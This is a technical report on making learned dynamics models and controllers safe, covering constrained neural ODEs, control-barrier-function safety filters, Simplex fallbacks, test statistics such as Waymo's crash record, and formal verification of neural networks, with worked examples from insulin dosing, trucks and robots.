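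### Correcting the weights while the model runs

Many safety rules are inequalities with no matching design in a catalogue, such as a curved region that a path must avoid. In *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, Xiao and colleagues handle these with a method called invariance propagation. Let h(x) ≥ 0 describe the permitted states. They require

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, where h is large, the state may move towards the edge quickly. At the edge itself, h may not fall at all. Control barrier functions apply the same condition to a controller's actions, but here it limits the model's own weights.

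The faulty insulin equation from the start of the report, dx/dt = u − 0.5x − 0.1, lets the predicted amount of insulin fall below zero when the pump is off (u = 0). With h = x and α(h) = h, the constraint requires the rate to be at least −x. At x = 1 the equation gives −0.6, which is allowed, but at x = 0.1 it gives −0.15, which is too low. An optimisation then finds the smallest change to the weights that satisfies the constraint. It moves the weight on x from −0.5 to −0.495 and the offset from −0.1 to about −0.05, which brings the rate to −0.1. The predicted level now approaches zero without crossing it. The prediction is possible but still wrong, because the true rate at x = 0.1 is −0.05.

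The program repeats this optimisation at every solver step. The optimisation is simple if the rule concerns only the last layer's weights. For earlier layers, Xiao and colleagues add an equation that governs how the weights change. They can also keep the weights fixed and adjust an outside input to the model.

In the first experiment, a neural ODE learned a spiral path and had to keep out of certain areas. Only the plain model, which had no corrections, entered them. Averaged over 100 trained models, the squared error was 0.49 for the plain model, 0.44 with corrections added after training and 0.55 with corrections during training. These differences were well within the spread between models. Correcting 6 weights in the last layer took about twice the plain model's running time, and correcting 100 took about eight times. For an earlier layer, the factors were about 8 and 19.

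The second experiment used two simulated walking and running robots, each described by 17 numbers, and limited every number to the range seen in the data. The corrected model kept all 34 limits without losing accuracy. In the third experiment, the neural ODE steered a car past another vehicle using noisy lidar, a laser distance sensor. The safety score must not be negative, and its lowest value was −17.3 for the plain network and 1.8 with the correction. A separate safety filter scored 24.6, but it kept the car unnecessarily far from the other vehicle, and its path error was 0.96 compared with 0.36.

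The method requires smooth networks and works less well in deep ones. The designer must also choose weights that can influence every output, or the optimisation may have no solution.

### Accuracy, cost and generality

| Method | Rules it can handle | How exactly they hold | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from a reference model | Closeness to any model that can be run | Within a tolerance set by cell size | Finding each input's cell |
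| HardNet's layer | Linear inequalities, at most two per output | Exactly | One formula |
| Projected neural ODE | Equations that the state must satisfy | Average violation below 10⁻¹⁰ | A small set of equations per step |
| Built-in structure | Laws with a known matching design | Up to solver error | Little for mass balance, more for energy |
| Invariance propagation | Smooth inequalities on the state | Exactly in continuous time | About 2 to 19 times the running time |

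Most earlier methods can enforce only certain kinds of constraint. Of the eight that *HardNet* lists, four need constraints that are the same for every input, and three handle only equations. The eighth handles general constraints but approaches them gradually, with no guarantee of satisfying them in a fixed number of steps.

Building in the right law often made long rollouts more accurate and otherwise changed little. Yu and colleagues found one exception, a simple spiral on which unconstrained models could be slightly more accurate by cutting through a forbidden region. But almost all the favourable results come from simulations, where the researchers knew the law was true because they had written the simulator.

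### When the constraint is wrong

A network built to always satisfy a constraint cannot learn from data that the constraint is wrong. Suppose a reference model limits glucose predictions to between 100 and 110 in one cell of the state space, but real patients in that cell fall to 60. The constrained prediction will be wrong by at least 40, however much data the network is trained on. Sridhar and colleagues prove that their constraints increase a network's error by only a bounded amount, but they assume that the real system conforms to the reference model.

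A penalty gives way to the data, though only if it is weak. With a penalty of λ times the squared violation and a lower limit of 100, training on patients at 60 settles at

(60 + 100λ)/(1 + λ)

This is 64 for λ = 0.1 and 96 for λ = 10. A penalty strong enough to prevent most violations of a true rule therefore enforces a false rule almost as strongly.

A constraint can be wrong because it applies a true law to the wrong system. A pendulum that loses 1% of its energy with each swing has 37% left after 100 swings, but a model built to conserve energy still predicts 100%. A constraint can also have the right form but the wrong constant. If a sensor reads the spring's starting position as 1.05 instead of 1, a projected model keeps the energy about 10% too high for the whole rollout.

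Limits learned from data deserve the most suspicion. The 34 limits on the simulated robots came from the ranges in the recordings, and a robot can physically exceed them. Djeumou and colleagues' hexacopter reached nearly twice the speeds in its training data, and a model with such limits could not have predicted those flights. The invariant compiler can likewise preserve a quantity that an algorithm found to be constant in the data, but if the recordings are short and the friction is slight, energy will look constant even though it isn't.

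A designer can reduce the danger by imposing only what the law states. In their insulin test, Sridhar and colleagues used a linear reference model that they had trained themselves. Staying close to it roughly fixes the size of insulin's effect on glucose as well as its direction, but only the direction is certain. Weaker rules may also bring most of the benefit. Pal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gruver and others, which found that Hamiltonian networks are accurate mostly because the network predicts accelerations and the model derives velocities and positions from them. This relation between acceleration, velocity and position holds with or without friction.

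Comparing a constrained model with an unconstrained one on new data can expose a wrong rule, but it can also make a true rule look wrong. In the diabetes records that Emerson and colleagues studied, the unconstrained network predicted low glucose best, perhaps because it had learned that people eat unrecorded snacks. A designer who trusted that comparison would have dropped a true rule. To tell a false rule from misleading records, someone has to change the input deliberately and measure the effect, for instance by giving a small dose of insulin without food under supervision.

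## Filtering unsafe actions at run time

A controller with a perfect model can still choose a dangerous action, so a safety filter limits its actions while the system runs. A learned component proposes each action, and the filter, a simpler component that engineers have checked, passes it on, alters it or replaces it.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks each action, a rule for overriding actions that fail the check, and a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set. The system stays safe if it starts in a state from which the fallback works and the filter overrides every action that fails the check. The learned component doesn't need its own safety proof, as long as the filter has a correct model of how actions change the state.

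### The barrier condition

As in Nagumo's test, h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. It is a control barrier function if, in every state in the set, some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

where a is a positive constant. Xiao and colleagues impose the same condition on a neural ODE's weights, whereas a filter applies it to actions.

The method owes much to Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, who had cars in mind. At each moment, a small optimisation finds the action u that minimises

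(u − proposed action)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −a·h

If the proposed action already meets the condition, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest action that does.

Suppose a robot is at distance h = 2 metres from a wall and its controller directly sets its speed u towards the wall, so that dh/dt = −u. If a is 1 per second, the safety condition dh/dt ≥ −ah becomes u ≤ h. If the controller commands 3 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 2. At 1 metre from the wall, the limit is 1 metre per second, so the robot keeps slowing down and never touches the wall.

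Real robots cannot change speed instantly. If the controller sets acceleration rather than speed, distance to the wall alone is not a barrier function, because no command can stop a robot in time when it is about to hit the wall at full speed. The designer has to include the braking distance, for instance with h = distance − v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the maximum deceleration.

Finding a good h is difficult for more complicated machines. Wang and colleagues recommend numerical methods that approximate the largest possible safe set when there are few state variables and the equations are known. With many variables, researchers often train a neural network to serve as h and then have to prove that it meets the condition.

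### How model error defeats a filter

Suppose the robot moves 0.5 metres per second faster than commanded, and the filter ignores this. The distance to the wall, h, then changes at a rate of −h − 0.5, which reaches zero only at h = −0.5, half a metre past the wall. The robot hits the wall after 1.6 seconds, still moving at 0.5 metres per second.

An engineer who assumes that the error never exceeds 0.5 can subtract 0.5 from the limit. The filter then allows u ≤ h − 0.5, or 1.5 metres per second at the start. If the assumption is correct, the true speed never exceeds h and the guarantee is restored, though the robot stops half a metre short of the wall if the error is zero. If the error is actually 0.8, the robot's resting point is 0.3 metres past the wall.

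*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety filter for a heavy truck that had to keep a safe distance from a vehicle braking hard from 16 metres per second. A cruise controller proposed an acceleration, the filter calculated the highest acceleration that the barrier condition allowed, and the truck's computer used the lower of the two. The filter kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the real truck, because the engine and brakes responded late. The actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 metres per second squared.

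The team set the error bound at 4.5 and added extra braking to the filter, which in most versions grew stronger as the gap closed. They tested nine settings with three runs each, and the truck kept the required distance with five of them. With one of these five, it had 0.35 metres to spare, but it normally followed 4.7 metres further back than the 25 metres the cruise controller aimed for. The most cautious setting added 25.4 metres, which doubled the gap.

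The proven guarantee is weaker than the test results. For the setting with 0.35 metres to spare, the proof guarantees only that the truck never comes more than 4.4 metres inside the required distance, provided the error stays below 4.5.

### Where the bound comes from

Alan and colleagues measured the largest error in their tests and rounded it up. This is practical when the source of the error is as complicated as a truck's brakes, but tests can easily miss a rare error. After 100 runs under the same conditions, the next run has about a 1% chance of a larger error than any before it. A heavier load or wet brakes could make a larger error much more likely.

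A designer can also derive a bound from known physical ranges, such as the lightest and heaviest load. Statistical methods can give a bound that holds with a stated probability, which makes the safety guarantee probabilistic too. In every case, the bound must cover the states the system will visit with the filter on, which may differ from the states in the tests.

### Switching to a simple controller

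The Simplex architecture, developed by Sha and others, replaces an unsafe action instead of adjusting it. An advanced controller runs the system until it proposes an action that would lead to a state from which a simple baseline controller could no longer guarantee safety. The baseline controller then takes over.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL and insulin she has already received will lower it to 90. Each further unit would lower it by another 50, so the 1 unit a network proposes would take it to 40, below the safe minimum of 70. A Simplex design with "pump off" as its baseline gives no more insulin, while a nearest-action filter gives 0.4 units, which takes her to exactly 70. According to Wang and colleagues, switching to a baseline, as Simplex does, restricts the controller least in principle because it acts only at the edge of the safe set, but repeated switching there can make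 a machine move erratically.

In the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in charge once it has taken over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to a neural network after retraining it. While the baseline controller runs the system, the network keeps proposing actions, but they are not carried out. A simulation checks each proposed action, and training penalises those that would put the system in an unrecoverable state.

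The team tested the design on a simulated patient, using a deliberately undertrained network and "pump off" as the fallback. Of the first 400 runs, 250 triggered a switch to the fallback and retraining. None of the remaining 9,600 did. The team then ran the original and retrained networks without the fallback from the same 1,000 starting states. The original network reached an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained one never did.

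The guarantee covers only low glucose. Turning off the pump cannot bring down high glucose, and a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. The simulated patient also followed the same equations as the safety check. If the insulin already in the patient above lowers her glucose by 60 instead of the predicted 30, it falls to 60 even with the pump off.

Another of their experiments shows that a filter can keep a network from learning to avoid unsafe actions. They trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum and replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one. Networks that learned only from the replacements still proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their original proposals never did. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a related approach in which robot policies train with the filter they will later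 use and learn to avoid triggering it.

### Glycemic Safety Tubes

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, do without a learned controller. They calculate insulin doses from a formula designed to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, without being told about meals. Their proof makes four main assumptions:

- The patient follows a standard model with three equations, whose uncertain parameters lie within known ranges.
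- Meals add glucose to the blood no faster than a known maximum rate.
- Estimates of glucose and of two insulin quantities that no sensor measures have errors within known bounds.
- The pump can deliver any rate from zero to a known maximum.

The proof also requires six inequalities to hold. For example, at a glucose level of 180 mg/dL, insulin must be able to remove glucose faster than the largest meal adds it. At 70, the formula already requires no insulin, and the body must raise glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. With the paper's average parameters and a normal fasting level of 80, the body raises glucose at 0.28 mg/dL per minute, or about 17 per hour, which is a small margin for a drug that keeps working for hours.

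The method estimates the unmeasured insulin quantities using the equations for an average patient, although the team calls it model-free. It sets each error bound at three standard deviations and assumes that errors never exceed it. If the errors are normally distributed, about one estimate in 370 will exceed its bound. With an estimate every five minutes, that is nearly one a day for each quantity.

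The simulations produced these results:

| Test | Time between 70 and 180 |
|---|---|
| Average patient, ten meals over three days | 100% |
| Patient three times as sensitive to insulin, same meals | 100% |
| 300 runs with varied patients, meals or both | 100% |
| Six patients in a 13-equation simulator, no meals | 99.65% |
| The same six patients with three meals | 93.4% |

In the more realistic simulator, glucose never fell below 70, but with meals it spent 6.6% of the time above 180, so the upper limit did not hold. Singh and colleagues say that their proof covers only the three-equation model. The proof also leaves out the time insulin takes to get from under the skin into the blood and the sensor's lag. Both delays make it harder to stop a fall in glucose in time.

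In the first two tests, a linear form of model predictive control also kept glucose in range 100% of the time. A standard controller with a barrier-function filter kept it in range 96.9% and 98.5% of the time. The new method took about 0.002 milliseconds per step and the predictive controller about 1 millisecond, but both are fast enough for a pump that doses every few minutes.

### A surgical robot with a learned model

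The filter's model can also be learned. In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural ODE on 100 demonstrations of each of several surgical tasks to predict how a robot's instrument moves in response to a command. One barrier function keeps the instrument out of a no-go zone, such as a sphere around a blood vessel. Another keeps the robot close to the demonstrated states, where the model should be accurate.

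The filter allows for model error in two ways. It tightens the barrier condition by the largest error observed in the predicted velocity. It also requires the condition to hold for every state whose distance from the current state is at most the largest observed prediction error. The paper's safety theorem assumes, without proof, that the true errors never exceed these observed maximums as long as the robot stays near the demonstrations.

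The tests covered three policies on four simulated tasks with two shapes of no-go zone. Without the filter, the instrument entered the zone in 47% to 100% of runs. With it, the instrument never entered the zone in 15 of the 24 combinations of policy, task and zone shape, and entered it in 2% to 18% of runs in the other nine. The theorem rules out any entry when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in those runs.

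One possible cause is that the filter pushes the robot into unfamiliar states. The worst result, 18%, came from a policy that imitated demonstrations of picking up gauze. In this test, the largest velocity error was more than six times as high with the filter as without it. An error bound measured without the filter could therefore be much too low.

Policies that avoided the zone often failed the task. Without the filter, the same kind of policy finished 99% of runs when it had to pick up a needle near a cylindrical zone, but it entered the zone every time. With the filter, it entered the zone in 5% of runs and finished only 12% without a collision. The most reliable policy had no collisions when filtered and finished 55% to 100% of its runs, depending on the task. The filter added about 1 to 4 milliseconds of computing time.

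On a real da Vinci research robot, this policy entered the zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none with it. Ten trials without an entry are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true entry rate of up to 26%. The researchers also gave the robot the location of each zone, whereas in an operation a person or another system would have to locate it in moving tissue.

### Plain limits on actions

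Simpler safeguards are in everyday use. Automatic emergency braking compares the distance to an obstacle with the closing speed and brakes when a collision seems imminent. Some insulin pumps, such as Medtronic's MiniMed 640G and Tandem pumps with Basal-IQ, suspend insulin when they predict low glucose. Trading firms block orders that exceed a set size or would take a position past a limit, and the law requires some of these checks.

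A filter that has been proved safe acts early enough that a safe action always remains, provided that its model and error bounds are right, whereas a plain threshold may act too late. Phan and colleagues' simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and needs 0.2 metres to stop. If a rule that brakes within 0.2 metres of an obstacle runs every 0.1 seconds, it may first act when the rover is only 0.12 metres away. Phan and colleagues instead simulate the next step and switch to braking if the rover would no longer have its full stopping distance plus a margin of 0.21 metres.

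A pump that stops insulin only when glucose falls to 70 mg/dL acts too late for a patient at 75 whose earlier dose will lower her glucose by another 30. But a rule based on measured glucose does not depend on a model, so it can be a useful backup for a model-based filter.

Order limits also differ in that they restrict what a firm can do without predicting what happens next. A firm that keeps to a limit of 10,000 shares at €100 still loses €120,000 if the price opens 12% lower. To apply a barrier to the loss itself, the firm would have to shrink its position to zero as the loss approached the maximum, so that random price movements could not push the loss over it. This works when prices move continuously, but an overnight fall can take the loss past the barrier in a single jump.

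### When no permitted action is left

If the barrier condition requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver, the optimisation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that identify where this can happen when the system's equations are linear. Two safety requirements can also conflict, for example when a car must keep its distance from both the vehicle ahead and the one behind.

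The designer has to decide in advance what the system does when the filter finds no safe action. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for a nearby safe action for a fixed number of steps and, if it finds none, uses a learned fallback policy. That policy needs its own evidence of safety. Stopping is a natural fallback for a rover on level ground, but a drone in the air needs one that keeps it flying.

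### Wrong or late measurements

A sensor error can do the same damage as a model error. If the robot's distance sensor reads 0.5 metres too high, the filter allows a speed of h + 0.5, and the resting point is again half a metre past the wall. Delay has a similar effect, since at 2 metres per second a reading 0.2 seconds old is off by 0.4 metres. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore says a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds.

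The survey also warns that guarantees proved in continuous time may not hold when a computer acts at intervals. Suppose the robot's filter updates the speed every 1.5 seconds and allows 2 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres. By the next update, the robot would have travelled 3 metres. If the filter limits speed to a times the distance, the interval must be no longer than 1/a, so a filter that permits a faster approach must also run more often.

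### The price of caution

A filter that changes actions as little as possible isn't always the best choice. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares what a robot can do after the filter intervenes. Retreating preserved much more task success than holding still. Two strategies that made only minimal corrections left considerably more danger than retreating did, probably because they kept the robot's load near the edge of the safe set, and they didn't measurably improve task success. Margins chosen for one load sometimes needed adjusting for another.

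Stronger intervention by a filter can make a system less safe. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) examines small drones that have learned to keep apart but receive inaccurate satellite position data. The barrier filter checked only the next step, while the learned policy planned manoeuvres over a longer period. At the most aggressive setting, the filter disrupted those manoeuvres so much that near-collisions were almost as common as in the baseline.

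A filter that keeps a robot safe can also leave it stuck. If the goal is directly behind a round obstacle, the controller keeps steering straight ahead and the filter keeps cancelling the motion. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a filter that simulates several candidate actions for a robot controlled by a large neural network, then chooses among them. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of runs that succeeded fell from 88% to 83% with the filter, but the share that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 percentage points. Computing time was a bigger obstacle, because each decision covers 0.25 seconds of motion and the filter took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the proposed action looked safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it did not. The filter must also start each simulation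 from an exact copy of the present state, which a real robot cannot provide.

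## Proving that a learned model is safe to use

A safety filter works only if its model's errors stay below a known bound. Engineers can test the system many times and count the failures, or they can prove a statement about every state in a region. Tests on the real machine include faults that nobody thought of, but they reveal little about rare failures. A proof also covers rare cases, but it applies to the real machine only if the machine follows the equations used in the proof.

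### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

3/n

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a pump that doses every five minutes would fail almost once a day. A market model that never failed in 700 trading days could still fail about once a year. If one of n trials fails, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

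The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Trading days in a calm period don't resemble a crisis, and neighbouring days aren't independent. Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but the bound then applies to failures in the simulator.

In 2016 the research organisation RAND examined how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Road crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* says a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than 12 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

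### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo has now almost covered RAND's distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its published reductions imply roughly these counts:

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
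| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but the difference from the human figure is too large to be luck. The upper limit of the 95% interval is about 8.8 crashes, which would still be 85% below the human figure if that figure is right.

The comparison doesn't answer RAND's question about deaths, because its most serious category combines them with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would fall just short of RAND's standard. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change, but Waymo has changed its software repeatedly, including after the recalls described earlier.

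The figures for human drivers also have limits. Waymo adjusts them for the districts its cars drive in, but not for the time of day. They cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and exclude freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results therefore can't be applied to snow or country roads.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, though that figure covers a different kind of crash and includes later driving.

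There is strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Waymo called its data "unequivocal" in a post of 24 September 2026, but on its data page it is more careful about what follows from them, and leaves whether the cars are "safe enough" to a separate review before each software release. The crash record covers the whole vehicle, so it can't be used to determine how accurate any one learned model inside it is.

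### Bounding a network by hand

A proof about a network has to cover infinitely many inputs, so it works with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with one input x, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose y is the predicted amount of a drug in the blood, and the designer wants to prove that it is never negative. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1, so y, the first minus the second, is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't rule out a negative amount, even though y actually lies between 0 and 1.

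The bounds are loose because the calculation ignores that both neurons receive the same x. An output of −1 would require x to be −1 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. In a deep network, each layer's bounds are calculated from the loose bounds of the layer before, so they get looser with each layer.

Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges limits how far the neurons can disagree about x:

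| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Splitting once at zero proves that y is never negative. Splitting the upper half again proves that y never exceeds 1.5. This takes little computation with one input, but cutting each of seven inputs into eight ranges makes about 2 million boxes.

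Verifiers can avoid many splits by using straight lines as bounds. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output is exactly x + 1, and the second's is at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. Subtracting the second from the first shows that y is at least (x + 1)/2 and at most 1. Since (x + 1)/2 is never negative, y lies between 0 and 1, and these limits are exact even without splitting. CROWN, a widely used verification method, applies such bounds through a whole network. The lines fit less closely in larger networks, so verifiers usually need both linear bounds and splitting.

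Exact methods instead work through the possible combinations of on and off neurons, as Kushner and colleagues did for neural networks that predict blood glucose. The computing time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Following a closed loop

Reachability analysis extends these bounds over time. It starts from a set of possible states, bounds the controller's actions for all of them, and then bounds every possible next state. The result becomes the starting set for the next step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for all the steps analyzed.

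Let x be a car's offset from the centre of its lane in metres. Each second a controller moves the car by u = −0.5x, so the next offset is x + u = 0.5x. If the car starts anywhere between −1 and 1, it is within a millimetre of the centre after ten seconds.

A calculation that treats x and u as unrelated gives a very different answer. If x is between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and x + u appears to range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the range is about 58 metres either way, which makes the bounds useless even though the car is behaving correctly. Substituting the controller's formula for u before bounding simplifies x + u to 0.5x and removes the problem. With a neural controller, a verifier can use CROWN's lines in place of the formula, though their slack still adds to the range at every step.

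The shape of the set causes a similar loss. If the state rotates by 45 degrees per step and the verifier draws an upright box around the result each time, the box grows by a factor of 1.41 per step. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide, although the true set has only rotated.

Errors in the model add up as well. Suppose the true next distance can differ from 0.5x by up to 0.1. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 then maps into itself, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. This proves, without following the car step by step, that a car starting in the interval stays in it forever. The proof works because the controller pulls the car towards the centre.

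### A certified region for a segway

In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) proved forward invariance for a simulated segway, a two-wheeled platform that falls over without constant correction. Its state consists of its tilt, how fast the tilt is changing, and its forward speed. The known equations of motion and a neural network controller together form a neural ODE.

Training adjusted both the controller and an oval safe set around the upright position. The set contains all states where V, a measure of how far the state is from upright, is at most 0.15. The team had to show that V does not increase anywhere on the set's edge. They covered the edge with a fine grid of points and used CROWN to bound the change in V throughout a small box around each point.

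They also wanted the proof to hold if the physical constants in the equations were wrong by up to 2%. In simulations from 1,000 difficult starting states, these shares of runs stayed in the set:

| Training method | Exact constants | Worst constants within 2% | What the team proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58% | 50% | Nothing |
| Penalty on rising V | 90% | 53% | Nothing |
| The same, with samples concentrated on the edge | 100% | 69% | Safe with exact constants |
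| The same penalty, with training on the worst constants | 100% | 98% | Safe with exact constants |
| Both additions | 100% | 100% | Safe within 2% |

The third controller was proved safe for the exact equations, yet it left the safe set in 31% of runs when the constants were slightly wrong. Any safety proof can fail in this way if the model it assumes is inaccurate. Extending the proof to cover the 2% range of constants raised the computing time from 3.1 seconds to 55 minutes. The extended proof allows for wrong constants but not for forces missing from the equations, such as a push from a passer-by.

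### Certified approximations

A proof about a simple network can also apply to a more complicated system if the two never differ by more than a known amount. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, certify that a network N stays within ε of known equations f at every state in a region. The true system then obeys

dx/dt = N(x) + d

where no component of the disturbance d exceeds ε. If N is safe under every such disturbance, so is the original system.

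In each box of states, the method replaces the curved function f with a straight-line approximation and a bound on the error. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the tangent at 0.5 is off by at most 0.25. Halving the box cuts this maximum error to about 0.06. A verifier then searches the box for a state where the network might differ from f by more than ε. If it finds one, the program checks the true equations there and reports the violation if it is real. If it was a false alarm, the program splits the box further. It splits along the variables that cause the curvature, which saves much computation when some of the equations are linear.

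The largest physical system in the tests was a spacecraft with seven state variables. The new method took 94.5 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor to certify a network with three layers of 64 neurons for it. The previous method, which works on the nonlinear equations directly, had not finished after an hour. On a water tank with one variable, the new method took 0.56 seconds, compared with 459 seconds for the previous one.

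Another network predicted 50 future states of a simple system at once. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.04, well below the permitted 0.1. The verifier still found 29 states where the error exceeded this limit. It certified 99.03% of the region, so a designer could in principle keep the system inside the certified part.

The team also certified one learned model against another. They trained a network with 4.2 million weights on paths of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, then trained a smaller network with 67,000 weights to imitate it. Checking that the two networks stayed within 0.6 of each other took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes. The certificate does not limit the large network's errors about the Lorenz system, which the small network inherits.

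### Certificates for systems with random shocks

If random shocks can push a system anywhere, nobody can prove that it will always stay safe, but a proof can limit the probability of failure. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, look for a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and at least β at every unsafe state, and falls on average until the system reaches its goal. The system then reaches the goal before an unsafe state with probability at least

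1 − 1/β

If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, it can reach 20 in at most 5% of cases. With β = 20, the system therefore succeeds at least 95% of the time.

For a system with one variable, the average rate of change of V is f·V′ + ½g²·V″, where f is the drift and g the diffusion. Consider

dx = −x dt + 0.5x dW

and try V = x². Its average rate of change is −2x² + 0.25x² = −1.75x², which is negative everywhere except at zero. Starting between −1 and 1, the system therefore gets close to zero before x reaches 4.5 in either direction with at least 95% probability, since 4.5² is just over 20.

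For harder systems, Kong and colleagues train a neural network to serve as V. They divide the states into cells and calculate the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell. The training loss is the sum of these violations, so a loss of zero proves that every condition holds at every state. The program splits cells that still have violations and merges neighbouring cells that easily satisfy the conditions.

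In the scaling tests, this method took 14 seconds for a system with two variables, 11 minutes for three, 71 minutes for four and almost 32 hours for five. The five-variable proof used 342,208 cells. An earlier method ran out of memory with three variables. The team also trained a controller and a certificate together for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft as it moves from near-hover to forward flight. This took 23 hours. The proof guarantees success in at least 95% of runs, and every simulated run succeeded.

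### Most states are not all states

For ten variables, Kong and colleagues checked a million randomly chosen states instead of cells. They adjusted the last layer of V until the conditions held at every sampled state, which took 94 seconds. With 99.9999999% confidence, the conditions then hold everywhere except in a set of states where a new sample, drawn the same way, has at most a 0.013% chance of landing.

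This result is much weaker than a proof, because in ten dimensions a region with a tiny share of the volume can still extend a long way. If the samples are spread evenly, a cube holding 0.013% of the volume covers 41% of the range of every variable, and the system could pass through such a region on every run. The paper's success probability of 99.9994% holds only if the conditions are also true inside the exceptional set, which the sampling cannot show.

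The largest physical system in these studies with a proof covering every state has seven variables, or five if the system has random shocks. Huang and colleagues also certified an image classifier whose state has ten numbers, but their proof succeeded for only 42% of test images on the harder dataset and needed 41 million grid points. The simulated walking robots in an earlier example had 17 state variables each, and a model that predicts camera images has far more. The number of variables isn't the only obstacle, since the three-variable Lorenz comparison took far longer than the seven-variable spacecraft.

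### What a proof leaves open

A system with a correct safety proof can still be dangerous if the proved property is too narrow or the allowed failure rate is too high. The car that stays within 0.2 metres of the lane's centre can hit a lorry parked there, because the proof covers only the car's position in the lane. The tilt-rotor's guarantee allows one failure in 20 runs, which is more than passengers would accept.

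Proofs also tend to assume that the controller knows the true state. If the sensor error is bounded, the calculation can include it as another disturbance. For example, if the lane sensor is off by up to 0.2 metres, the controller's move is off by up to 0.1 metres, and the guaranteed interval doubles to 0.4 metres either side of the centre. This method doesn't cover a sensor that fails completely, because its error has no such bound.

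Changing a single weight can invalidate a safety proof. The segway's simpler proof takes seconds to repeat, but a model that adapts after every measurement would change before a day-long proof finished. A designer could instead prove safety with a margin and then allow only updates that keep the new model close to the old one. Proving that the two models are close is the same problem as comparing the large and small Lorenz networks, and can be just as slow.

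### Evidence for the error bound

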